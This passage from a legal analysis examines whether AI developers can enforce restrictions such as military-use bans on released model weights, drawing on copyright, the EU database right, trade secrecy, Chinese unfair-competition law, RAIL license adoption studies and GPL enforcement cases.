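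Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation. A programmer makes creative choices in writing the source code, and a compiler converts it for the machine. Weights have no human-written original. This seems to be the better argument, but it relies on authorship and does little to show that weights are too functional for copyright. The American question therefore mostly depends on how much control people have over training. Even Douyin, which commissioned 50,000 drawings, would struggle to meet that test, because the artists who drew them did not choose the numbers in the model.

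A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. But the United States has no separate database right, and copyright in a compilation requires a creative selection. Henderson and Lemley do not think collecting "everything available for scraping on the internet" counts as one. A developer that filtered its data creatively might own a copyright in the dataset, but the firm in the example never copies the dataset.

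### Europe and the database right

European law leads to a similar result on copyright. EU law protects a computer program only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that this protection does not cover what the program does. 邵 (2025), in *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案*, a Chinese article on how European law treats large models, concludes that copyright doesn't suit these models, partly because they are the wrong kind of subject matter. 邵 sees more room in patent law, where the European Patent Office has revised its examination standards, but expects patents to protect a model only in specific applications.

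A patent, unlike copyright, gives its owner control over the use of an invention, which is the conduct that use restrictions target. But a developer that wants to keep armies from using its model is unlikely to have invented and patented a military application of it.

The EU also has a database right, which American law lacks. A 1996 directive lets the maker of a database stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of its contents, if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting them. The right requires no creativity and lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment starts a new term. This looks promising for a company that has spent heavily on producing model weights.

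The first obstacle is the definition of a database, which must consist of independent items that users can access individually. The Court of Justice has explained that items are independent if they keep their informative value when separated. A phone book entry meets this test because it still gives someone's number on its own, but a single weight of 0.1 has no informative value outside its model.

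The second is the kind of investment that counts. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the court held that money spent on finding and checking existing data counts, but money spent on creating data does not. The horse-racing authority had created its lists of runners by organizing the races, and a developer likewise creates its weights by training the model. A training dataset is a better candidate for the right, but again the firm doesn't copy it.

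An American developer would also have difficulty claiming the right, because the directive reserves it for nationals and residents of EU countries and for companies formed and based there, unless the EU has agreed to extend it to others. The French developer Mistral could qualify, but an American company would probably need a European subsidiary that had itself made the investment. The right covers only acts inside the EU, so it could help if the targeting firm rented servers in Germany, but not if the firm trained the model in its own country.

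### Other people's works inside the weights

Recent European judgments on weights have not settled who owns them, because the plaintiffs sued over the copying of existing works. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters. It found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and that the weights therefore contained copies of them. GEMA has also sued the music generator Suno in Munich over output that it says closely resembles songs in its repertoire.

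A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London had reached a different view of another model, Stable Diffusion. The judge rejected Getty Images' argument that the model was an infringing copy of its photographs, because the weights did not store or reproduce them.

In all three disputes, the plaintiffs assert rights in songs or photographs, not in the weights. If a model contains such works, the songwriter or photographer may have a claim against the developer and others who copy the model. The developer gains no rights of its own, just as a person who photocopies a novel doesn't acquire the copyright in it.

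Henderson and Lemley imagine one way a developer could benefit. A company could write some text, own the copyright in it, and deliberately make its model memorize it. Anyone who copied the weights would also copy the text, so the company could set terms for permission to copy it. The Munich court's reasoning would help such a company in Germany. But Henderson and Lemley call the theory technically dubious and doubt that developers would argue it, because copyright owners use the same theory to attack developers' models. A state that had suspended foreign copyrights would also have suspended the copyright in the planted text.

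### Why secrecy ends when the developer publishes

Trade secrecy is often the most useful right for an AI company that keeps its model private. In *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 吴 and 郑 (2026) point out that trade secrecy covers many kinds of information and requires neither registration nor disclosure. They take a Shenzhen case over a recommendation algorithm to show that an algorithm can be a trade secret even if it uses existing models.

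Article 39 of TRIPS requires members to protect information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a public download page are not secret, so they do not qualify. A license that forbids certain uses does not change this, because it limits what users may do with the weights but not who can obtain them.

Meta might have had an argument that the first LLaMA's weights were secret, because it gave them only to approved researchers. If those researchers owed Meta a duty of confidentiality, the leak breached it, and Meta could have pursued whoever was responsible. But once the weights had spread by torrent, they were no longer secret from anyone, including researchers in Beijing.

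Even Douyin, which had not published its model, did not rely on trade secrecy. Zhong Lun thinks this was wise. Douyin had no evidence that Yiruike had obtained the model through a former employee or in some other unlawful way, so Yiruike had most likely extracted it by technical means. Yiruike could have called this reverse engineering, which is a defense to a trade-secret claim in China.

### Could the developer use Article 2 against a military user?

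Publication does not necessarily end a claim under Article 2. In another case in the Beijing collection, a company recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and released 200 of them under an open license. A firm that sold data storage, labeling and training services then offered those 200 hours for download on its site. The company said the firm did this to make visitors register as members. The Beijing Internet Court found no copyright, because the selection and arrangement were not original, and no trade secret, because the company had published the recordings, but it still found unfair competition.

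The court treated compliance with the open license as an important test of commercial ethics in the data business. It awarded 100,000 yuan plus 2,300 yuan in costs, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision. Zhong Lun asks whether courts might treat breaches of open-model licenses the same way. If they did, a use restriction could have some legal force in China even without copyright or a contract.

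Suppose the firm building the targeting system is Chinese, and the American developer sues it in Beijing under Article 2. The developer can show that it invested heavily in the model, that the firm could have downloaded it, and that the license forbids military use. But it would need access to the firm's model to prove copying. Experts compared the models in the Douyin case, but an arms manufacturer will resist handing over a weapons system for inspection. A published paper that names the base model, as the ChatBIT paper did, would supply some of the missing evidence.

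Showing competition is a bigger problem for the developer. Yiruike took users from Douyin, and the data firm offered the same recordings as the company that had made them. The targeting firm takes no customers from the developer, because it sells to an army that the developer refuses to serve. A 2022 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court defines competitors broadly, as businesses that might contest each other's opportunities or damage each other's competitive advantage. Beijing courts have also held a man liable for selling software that snatched tickets on a ticketing platform, even though he argued that he did not compete with the platform. However, his software had flooded the platform with traffic and raised its costs, whereas a downloaded model runs on the targeting firm's own machines and costs the developer nothing.

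The developer's best argument is perhaps that military use damages its reputation and so weakens its position in the market, but this argument is weak. Because the developer gave the weights away, it cannot complain that the firm avoided the cost of training a model. It would have to show that customers had left because of what the firm did, and persuade a Chinese judge that supplying the country's own army violates commercial ethics. If the defendant were the Academy of Military Science, the claim might fail even earlier, because Article 2 regulates businesses.

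A Chinese cloud company that violated the license by hosting the model to attract paying customers would be a much easier target. Article 2 therefore seems better suited to protecting a license's commercial terms than its ban on military use, the reverse of what Henderson and Lemley expect of American contract law.

### Would a suspension reach unfair competition?

Suppose China suspended its TRIPS obligations toward the United States. Article 2 of TRIPS requires members to follow the main provisions of the Paris Convention, and Article 10bis of that convention requires effective protection against unfair competition. But TRIPS defines intellectual property as seven listed categories, which include copyright and undisclosed information and exclude unfair competition in general. A government could argue that TRIPS never covered general unfair-competition law.

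That argument would probably fail. Trade names are also missing from the seven categories, but in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body held that TRIPS covers them because the Paris Convention protects them. In 2018 a WTO panel considered the merits of complaints under Article 10bis against Australia's plain packaging for cigarettes, and rejected them. A suspension of all TRIPS obligations would therefore most likely include the duty to protect against unfair competition, but a suspension limited to copyright would not.

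Either way, suspending the treaty obligation would not itself change Chinese law. American companies could still sue under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law until China's legislature or another competent authority excluded them. China would still owe them protection under the Paris Convention, which it has joined separately. A decree that canceled only American copyrights would not prevent a case like Douyin's.

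A compulsory license might do more damage. Yiruike acted unfairly partly because it used the weights without permission, and a firm with the state's permission could say it had followed the rules. A judge would find it awkward to call the firm's use a breach of commercial ethics.

Iran belongs to the Paris Convention but not to the Berne Convention, so it must protect American developers against unfair competition but has no duty to protect their copyright. However, Article 10bis of the Paris Convention covers only acts of competition, and a Tehran firm that builds targeting software for the Iranian army does not compete with an American company that is barred from selling to that army.

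## Responsible AI Licenses

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) rely on a flow-down clause to apply a list of forbidden uses to people who never dealt with the developer.

### The annex and the flow-down clause

BigScience, an international research collaboration, wrote such a license for BLOOM, a language model it released in 2022. *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022), as reproduced in the database ScanCode LicenseDB, adapts Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. Anyone may copy, modify and redistribute BLOOM for free, but an annex forbids 13 uses. For example, nobody may use BLOOM to give medical advice or to help the police predict who will commit a crime, and anyone who publishes its text must disclose that a machine wrote it.

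The flow-down clause requires anyone who distributes BLOOM, or a model derived from it, to include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs the model. Distributors must also tell recipients about the restrictions and give them a copy of the license. The definitions are broad enough that offering the model as an online service counts as distribution, and a new model trained on BLOOM's output to imitate BLOOM counts as a derivative.

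Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came out three months later under a close adaptation of BLOOM's license, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). The license forbids 11 uses and drops BLOOM's bans on impersonation and on undisclosed machine-written text. Its preamble allows people to release derivatives under different terms as long as they keep at least the same restrictions.

Neither annex mentions weapons or armies. Both forbid uses that violate applicable law, but a firm building a targeting system for its own government probably complies with the law where it works. A developer that wants to keep its model out of weapons has to add a clause, and few did at first. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) compared the main licenses of this kind and found only two that banned building or optimizing military weapons.

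### From the developer to the final user

Suppose the developer copies BLOOM's license and adds a ban on military use. A company fine-tunes the model to read satellite images and publishes the result. A mirror site copies it, and the targeting firm downloads it from the mirror. If copyright covers weights, which is doubtful, and local law protects the developer, its legal position at each step is as follows.

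| Who has the model | Contract with the developer | Copyright claim for breaking the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner who clicked to accept | Yes | Yes, if the term is a condition |
| Mirror that kept the annex | Arguable | Yes, if the term is a condition |
| Firm that received the annex | Arguable | Yes, if the term is a condition |
| Firm that received only the weights | Probably none | Yes, because it has no license to breach |

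The middle rows are arguable because of how BigScience drafted the grant. Each contributor licenses the model directly to "You", meaning anyone who uses it. The firm's permission to use the weights therefore comes from the developer, not from the mirror, which helps the developer argue that a firm that received the license accepted its terms. It also means that a mirror that deletes the annex can't give the firm broader rights than the developer granted. A firm that receives the weights without the license is worse off under copyright law than one that receives both, but better off under contract law because it agreed to nothing.

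The fine-tuner may also release its version under its own license with the restrictions copied in, which gives the firm a contract with the fine-tuner. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell points out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) that the clause requires an enforceable provision without specifying who may enforce it. It could be the original developer, the fine-tuner or a person harmed by the misuse. Mitchell could also argue both ways on whether a fine-tuner that must "require" its users to comply has to threaten or sue those who don't.

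BLOOM's license also leaves gaps that Meta's Llama 2 license fills. It names no governing law or court. The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", so a plaintiff would first have to establish which of them owned what. No clause ends the copyright license when a user breaks the rules, and the grant is "irrevocable", though subject to the license's terms. The duties on redistribution follow the words "provided that You meet the following conditions", which is how lawyers usually write a condition. The use restrictions have no such wording, although they appear under a heading that refers to conditions of usage. A court could therefore find it easier to treat deleting the annex as infringement than building the weapon.

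### When one link is in a repudiating state

Suppose the mirror is in a country that has suspended American copyrights, and the targeting firm is in a country that still protects them. The mirror's operator deletes the annex and offers the weights for download. The copying is lawful in the operator's country, so the developer has at most a contract claim against the operator.

Because copyright is territorial, the suspension does not cover the copy that the firm makes in its own country. The mirror thus removes the firm's contract with the developer but not the developer's copyright. If weights don't qualify for copyright, the developer has no claim against the firm under either contract or copyright.

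If the firm is also in the repudiating state, the developer has no claim against it, even if copyright covers weights. The fine-tuner may be in California and have assets worth suing for, but it kept the annex and broke no promise. The remaining possible defendant is the mirror, which may have no company behind it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), a study of the sites that host models, lists a peer-to-peer system called Shoggoth that had no content policy and no known home jurisdiction.

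If the fine-tuner is the one in the repudiating state, the developer can sue only for breach of the contract the fine-tuner clicked to accept, and anyone who later receives the weights without the annex is in the same position as the mirror's customers.

BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. In the FAQ of its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licenses, cites this right as one way to enforce them. The developer cannot exercise this right over a copy that runs offline.

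### How many models carry the restrictions

RAIL licenses spread quickly on Hugging Face. McDuff and colleagues found them on 1 percent of licensed model repositories in September 2022, 10 percent in January 2023 and 24 percent in January 2024, when 174,163 repositories had a license. That made RAIL the second most common type of license, after Apache, though it ranked fourth by downloads.

Image generators were the largest group because many people had modified Stable Diffusion. Much of the growth therefore came from people reusing a restricted model and keeping its license, as the flow-down clause requires.

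For the first part of a later study, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), an overlapping team of McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues ran a website that generates custom RAIL licenses. Users choose what they are licensing, receive ten mandatory restrictions and can add any of 15 optional ones. They generated 308 licenses between March 2024 and May 2025, not counting obvious tests. All 308 ban use "for weaponry or warfare", because that restriction is mandatory. Only 17 percent include the optional, more specific ban on building military weapons or aiding nuclear proliferation, and 16 percent include one on military surveillance.

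These figures are weak evidence about developers in general, because people who visit a RAIL generator have already decided they want restrictions. Someone who generates a license also may not release a model under it.

The second part covered 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Of the licensed models, 12.1 percent used RAIL licenses and 61.5 percent used conventional open-source licenses. The paper presents this as continued adoption, and the number of RAIL models did rise, from 41,700 in January 2024 to about 79,000. But their share fell by half, assuming the two studies classified licenses the same way.

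Despite the paper's title, the team did not measure how many users obey the restrictions. They argue that nobody has adequate tools to do so. Software can detect that a project contains a restricted model, but not whether the project is a chatbot for tourists or a system for choosing targets. They suggest fingerprints hidden in models, watermarks in output and channels for public complaints. These all require someone outside the firm to see the model, its output or its effects, which is unlikely if the firm works on a military network.

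### Where the restrictions get lost

Researchers can more easily measure whether the license's label survives as people reuse the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 pairs of original and fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. The license differed in about 15 percent of pairs, and most of the changes were from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. Google's Gemma license, for instance, requires distributors to pass on its terms, which include a list of forbidden uses. When fine-tuners replaced it, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such a list. The other 85 percent of pairs aren't all cases of restrictions surviving, because many of the original models had none.

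The losses are much greater when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects and found that only 0.4 percent of the links from models with AI-specific licenses led to a project with a license of that type. The later *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and put the figure at 4.2 percent. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a license with use restrictions. Of the 321 applications in that study that used it and declared a license, 314 did not declare one of that type.

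These numbers probably overstate how often anyone broke a license. Both studies compared license labels, not full legal texts, and a RAIL license lets an application's own code carry a different license if the restrictions still accompany the model. An application on GitHub also usually fetches the weights from Hugging Face rather than including them, so the original license may still be easy to find. But a user who reads only the application's license will normally learn nothing about the ban. If the model's developer later argues that this user accepted the terms by using the model, the user can reasonably respond that they had no notice of them.

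### Are the restrictions too vague to enforce?

In a critique on the software company Sonar's website, written soon after the release of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion, a lawyer objects that the annex compresses whole fields of law into a page. Criminal and product liability statutes run to hundreds of pages, and thousands more pages of court decisions interpret them. A one-line version is bound to forbid some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct.

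A researcher in linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text, complained in the Hugging Face discussion *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License* that the duty to label machine-written text affected the entire field. The license of Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that Gorwa and Veale discuss, forbids using the model to harm "minors and/or living beings in any way", which, read literally, covers pest control as well as weapons.

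Vagueness matters less in the running example, because software that picks targets for an army falls under "weaponry or warfare" on any sensible reading. A border guard's use of the satellite-image model is harder to classify, and courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. But the developer's main difficulty with the targeting firm is finding a right to enforce and a court that will enforce it, and better drafting of the annex would not solve that.

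Supporters of RAIL don't expect many lawsuits. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each developer's discretion and argues that the possibility of enforcement deters people even when nobody enforces the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues add that corporations employ legal teams to make sure they comply with the agreements they accept.

The critique on Sonar's site partly agrees. According to it, the ban on medical advice is likely to have some effect because hospitals and medical device makers have large compliance departments, but the ban on harassment is likely to have practically none because serial harassers don't read licenses. A military contractor also has lawyers, and if it sells abroad or relies on foreign banks, it might avoid a model whose license forbids its business. A contractor whose only customer is the government that suspended the copyrights has little to fear. Mitchell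 thinks a credible legal threat can deter surprisingly well, but mainly people whom a functioning legal or reputational system can hold to account.

The restrictions also give hosting sites a reason to remove models, and this has had a visible effect. Hugging Face's content policy covers material that violates an applicable license. In August 2023, the company took down a model that could apparently sing anything in Xi Jinping's voice. Gorwa and Veale report that its staff cited a clause in the underlying software's license that banned political and religious uses. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had requested the removal, and it is unclear whether any government was behind the request. Two years earlier, GitHub received a similar request based on Chinese law and apparently left many of the listed projects accessible from Europe.

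A license clause thus led to the worldwide removal of a satirical model without a court order. A site could remove a fine-tuned targeting model the same way. Hugging Face could do so even without a license violation, because its policy also covers content that promotes weapons development. Removal would at least make the model harder for the next firm to find.

### Why obey, or break, a restriction at all?

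A firm that dislikes a restriction can use another model. In a 2025 study, McDuff and colleagues list Llama, Gemma and Falcon among the well-known model families whose licenses restrict use. They list Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as having open-source licenses without such restrictions. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025.

Some developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. Stable Diffusion was released under a RAIL license, then an open-source one, then a RAIL license again. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1, a reasoning model it built on V3, under the MIT license, which has no use restrictions. A firm that V3's license would have hindered could therefore use R1 instead and have to do little more than keep DeepSeek's copyright notice.

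Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT license. The license grants the right to deal in the software "without restriction" (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*). Its one added term, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". The license therefore permits use in a targeting system, which would have to display the name only if it exceeded one of those thresholds.

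Free alternatives matter more when they perform well, and Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, scored close to leading closed models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). K3 also has a nonstandard license, so a cautious firm would have to read it before assuming that K2's freedoms carried over. K3's weights alone occupy 1.56 terabytes, so running it takes expensive hardware, which an army can presumably afford.

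A firm gives up little by obeying one model's ban on military use if it can switch to an unrestricted model of similar strength, and the ban prevents little if the firm then builds the same weapon. The ban matters more if the restricted model is clearly better at the task, or if the firm has already spent months building on it and would find switching expensive. It would also matter more if every leading developer imposed the same ban, but many permit military use. As long as they do, a government that wants a capable model for its army can download one of theirs without suspending anyone's copyright.

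## How open-source licenses came to be enforced

Free-software licenses are the nearest precedent for use restrictions on model weights. They also impose terms on strangers who download something for free, and they too once looked unenforceable. In 2003 the software company SCO, which was suing IBM over Linux, argued that the best-known free-software license, the GNU General Public License (GPL), was void and violated the US Constitution. Courts in several countries have since enforced the GPL, but against a different kind of breach from the one that worries AI developers.

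### What the GPL requires

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, wrote the first GPL in 1989. It lets anyone copy, modify and distribute a program, but whoever distributes copies must also make the source code available, because object code alone is very hard to change. Version 2, as quoted in the Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), lets a distributor either ship the complete source code with the program or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone. A distributor that breaks the terms automatically loses its rights under the license.

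These duties begin with distribution. Version 2 of the GPL covers only copying, distribution and modification, and leaves people free to run the program for any purpose. A defense ministry could modify Linux to guide missiles, keep the modified code to itself and still comply with the license. The GPL's record is therefore good evidence that courts will enforce a public license's terms on copying, but weaker evidence that they will enforce bans on use, which the GPL does not contain.

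### Welte v. Sitecom

Harald Welte headed netfilter/iptables, a project that writes firewall software for Linux. Sitecom, a maker of network equipment, had put the project's code into a router's firmware. Sitecom published the firmware on its website in object code, without the source code, according to *GNU General Public License under German law*.

Welte asked the company to sign a declaration that it would stop. The company told Out-Law that it refused because the declaration amounted to an admission of guilt and exposed it to unlimited costs. According to WilmerHale's *Second Injunction Enforcing GPL Issued in Germany*, the Munich District Court barred Sitecom's German subsidiary in early April 2004 from distributing the router until it complied with the GPL. The court upheld the injunction on May 19, and Sitecom said it now followed the license.

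The court held that releasing a program under the GPL does not waive copyright in it. Sitecom therefore had little to gain from attacking the license, which was its only permission to distribute the code. If the GPL was invalid, Sitecom had no permission and was infringing copyright.

Welte's project had already settled several similar disputes out of court, and he later used the same approach against other companies. A mailing-list post, *German-GPL victorious in Frankfurt district court* (2006), contains a translation of a judgment in another of his cases.

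### Jacobsen v. Katzer

American courts reached the question later, in a case about software for model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed a group of hobbyists who wrote DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips in model locomotives, and gave it away under an open-source license called the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company copied parts of it into a competing commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and a description of its changes, all of which the license required.

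Jacobsen sued for copyright infringement and asked for a preliminary injunction. The trial court refused because it thought the license was so broad that Katzer's company had permission to copy the software even if it didn't comply with the notice requirements. That left Jacobsen with only a claim for breach of contract.

The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The court mainly hears patent appeals and had this case only because the parties were also disputing a patent, so it applied Ninth Circuit copyright law and California contract law. The Artistic License granted its rights "provided that" users met certain requirements, and in California those words usually create a condition. Katzer's company had not met the requirements, so it had copied without permission.

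Katzer argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because the program was free. The court answered that free distribution can bring a programmer users, reputation and improvements from strangers, and that the notices required by the license led people back to the project. It also said that a copyright owner may ask users to comply with license terms instead of paying.

The choice between copyright and contract largely decided what Jacobsen could win. The parties conceded at the hearing that there might be no way to calculate damages for breach of contract. In copyright cases, courts in the Ninth Circuit at the time presumed that an owner who was likely to win was suffering irreparable harm, which made an injunction much easier to get. The Federal Circuit noted doubts about that presumption, and the Ninth Circuit abandoned it in 2011. Jacobsen failed to get a preliminary injunction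 when the case returned to the trial court, but in the 2010 settlement Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent injunction.

### MDY v. Blizzard

Two years after *Jacobsen*, the Ninth Circuit limited a strategy that developers might have hoped to use, turning any rule into a copyright rule by writing "provided that" in front of it. The dispute was over World of Warcraft, an online game.

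MDY Industries sold Glider, a program that played the early levels of World of Warcraft for its users. Blizzard, the game's maker, banned such programs in its terms of use. Whenever someone plays, the computer copies the game's software into its working memory. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider had no permission to make that copy, and that MDY was liable for helping them infringe its copyright. The trial court agreed and entered judgment against MDY for $6.5 million on this and other claims.

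In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected the copyright theory for two reasons. The first was that Blizzard had put the ban in a section titled "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but nothing in that section made permission to play depend on obeying it. Courts prefer to read an ambiguous term as a covenant, because losing the whole license is a harsh penalty. BLOOM's license has a similar weakness, since it relies on a heading to make its use restrictions look like conditions.

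The second reason would apply even to a perfectly drafted license. A breach infringes copyright only if it exceeds the license and involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. The court borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which a license lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids reading the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, but reading the last ten pages is only a breach of contract, because copyright includes no right to control reading.

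Blizzard answered that running software always involves copying it. The court replied that this would let software companies turn any "disfavored conduct" into infringement and give them far more power than Congress intended. It required a connection between the condition and one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights, and found none because Glider neither copied nor altered the game. The court said failure to pay might be an exception, because payment is so closely tied to every commercial license.

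Software companies have good reasons to want the copyright claim. The court listed statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work, the infringer's profits, seizure of infringing copies, legal fees and a remedy against people who have no contract with the owner.

MDY still lost on one point. The Ninth Circuit held it liable under the DMCA for selling a tool that evaded Warden, a Blizzard program that checked players' computers for bots and disconnected those who used them. A company that hosts its model might be able to bring a similar claim against someone who helps banned users get back in, but released weights have no access control to evade.

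### A ban on military use as a condition

Suppose copyright covers the weights and the developer, having learned from both cases, grants permission to copy, modify and run them "provided that" nobody does so for military purposes. Whether the targeting firm infringes then depends on which of its acts the developer complains about.

An officer who reads the model's output and chooses a target copies nothing, so that act resembles reading the last ten pages. Running the model does copy the weights into memory, but the license allows that copying for other purposes, and Blizzard made the same argument and lost. If the firm downloaded the weights for a civilian project and the army later ran them unchanged, the developer probably has no copyright claim under *MDY*.

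The licensor has a stronger copyright claim if the firm fine-tunes the model, because that creates a modified version, and under *MDY* copyright can enforce a ban on unauthorized modified versions. The opinion also cites a case in which a builder had permission to use architectural plans for one project and used them for another. The owner of the plans was likely to prove infringement because the second project may have involved unauthorized copying. Permission to modify a model only for civilian purposes could be enforced the same way. If the firm then delivers the modified weights to the army, it also distributes them, and distribution is another of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

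The firm would reply that it did what the license lets a hospital do, and that the developer objects only to the customer. A judge might agree that the restriction merely targets conduct the developer dislikes. *MDY* does not settle the point, but a developer would do better to limit permission to modify and distribute than to ban military "use".

Following this advice weakens a contract claim, which survives preemption more easily if the complaint has little to do with copying. The developer can plead both claims as alternatives, but facts that help one will hurt the other.

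If the firm did all its copying abroad, preemption may not be an issue. American copyright law does not reach acts completed in another country, so the Ninth Circuit held in *Allarcom v. General Instrument* (1995) that the law did not displace state-law claims about them. That ruling would have helped Meta in a claim over ChatBIT, provided the researchers had agreed to the license.

The firm could also argue that it owns its copy of the weights. Under American law, the owner of a copy of a program may make the copies needed to run it without a license. Blizzard's players did not own their copies, partly because Blizzard tightly restricted transfers. A developer that lets anyone pass on its weights has a weaker argument that it kept ownership of every copy.

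A German court would apply its own test to copies made on rented German servers. German law lets an owner separate out a type of use in a way that binds everyone only if that use is technically and economically distinct, as paperbacks are from hardbacks. Military use of a general-purpose model may not qualify, because the same file serves both military and civilian uses.

### "Good, not Evil"

Software had use restrictions long before AI models did. In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularized the data format JSON, released code for it under the MIT license with one added sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Crockford later said he was reacting to the war on terror and the political talk of evildoers.

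Nobody seems to have sued over the clause, and a court would probably struggle to decide which armies are evil. Because of the clause, the Free Software Foundation classed the license as nonfree, and Debian, a version of Linux, kept code under it out of its main collection. According to Crockford, IBM's lawyers asked for an exception, and he gave IBM and its customers permission to use the software for evil. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation told its projects to stop including software under the license.

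Programmers wrote replacements, and the maintainers of the main Java version eventually moved it to the public domain. The clause therefore led careful organizations to use other code, and there is no sign that it hindered anyone Crockford had in mind. A ban on weapons work is much more precise than a ban on evil, but an arms maker can also avoid it by switching to other code.

### Putting a price on a free program

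Two later cases concerned companies that offered the same code either free under the GPL or for a fee without the GPL's obligations. The courts could use the fee to measure the loss.

Artifex, a California company, offers its PDF-processing program Ghostscript under either the GPL or a paid commercial license. The South Korean company Hancom built Ghostscript into its office software without publishing its own source code, as the GPL required, or buying a commercial license. Artifex sued in California for infringement and breach of contract, and in April 2017 the court refused to dismiss either claim. It found that Artifex had adequately alleged a contract because Hancom had used Ghostscript without a commercial license and had stated publicly that it was using the program under the GPL. Hancom then argued that a free license could not support damages. In September the court ruled that a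 jury could consider the price of the commercial license, and the parties settled that December.

Entr'ouvert, a French cooperative, wrote Lasso, a program that lets users log in once for several services. Orange used Lasso in a system it supplied for a French government website under a contract it won in 2005. Entr'ouvert sued in 2011. In 2019 a Paris court held that a party to a license could sue only for breach of contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal agreed in 2021. France's highest civil court overturned that position in 2022, following an EU Court of Justice ruling that software owners must keep their intellectual property remedies when a licensee breaks the license. On February 14, 2024, the Paris Court of Appeal found that Orange had infringed Entr'ouvert's copyright. Its award included €500,000 for lost income and €150,000 for moral harm.

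The two plaintiffs wanted to sell what the defendants had taken. A developer that refuses to license its model to armies at any price has no comparable fee to show, although it could point to what it charges companies. It presumably wants an injunction, and it might still get one.

### Can someone other than the owner sue?

Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity, bought a Vizio television in 2018, found GPL software in it and asked for the source code. It considered the answers inadequate and sued Vizio in California in 2021. The charity had not written the code, but it claimed that the GPL exists partly for the benefit of people who receive the software. According to DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders had brought all earlier American suits over version 2 of the GPL.

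In December 2023, the court held that copyright law did not preempt the charity's contract claim and let the case continue, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). Two years later, the judge tentatively ruled that Vizio owed the charity the source code, but decided in February 2026, after a hearing, that a jury had to resolve the remaining factual disputes. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that these disputes concern the purpose of the license and a television menu that allegedly offered to supply the code. The charity may struggle to prove a financial loss, but the court could order Vizio to hand over the code.

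The court had scheduled the trial for August 2026, but Software Freedom Conservancy now gives the date as "late 2026" and lists the case as ongoing. No court has yet ruled that a buyer can enforce the GPL.

A victory for the charity could also matter for use restrictions, because a developer often has little reason to sue. A person injured by the targeting system might claim that the ban on military use was meant to protect people like them. This would extend the charity's argument considerably, because the GPL promises recipients the source code, whereas a use restriction promises its potential victims nothing directly. The injured person would still need a court with power over the firm.

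On December 23, 2025, the Orange County Superior Court ruled for Vizio on one point, holding that version 2 of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software on a working television. The judge reasoned that the license could easily have included such a duty but did not. Software Freedom Conservancy says it never claimed so broad a duty. A developer that releases model weights should expect a similarly literal reading of its license. If the license bans "weaponry", a California judge may not extend the ban to software that schedules an army's fuel deliveries.

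### Chinese courts and the GPL

Chinese courts have enforced the GPL as well. The company Luohe published VirtualApp, which runs Android apps inside another app, under version 3 of the license. Other Chinese companies put it into their own apps without releasing the source code. In April 2021 a Shenzhen court treated the GPL as a contract that users enter by using the software. It held that the defendants lost their permission to use VirtualApp when they failed to publish their code, and it awarded Luohe 500,000 yuan for infringement. A Guangzhou court reached a similar result in a second case later that year.

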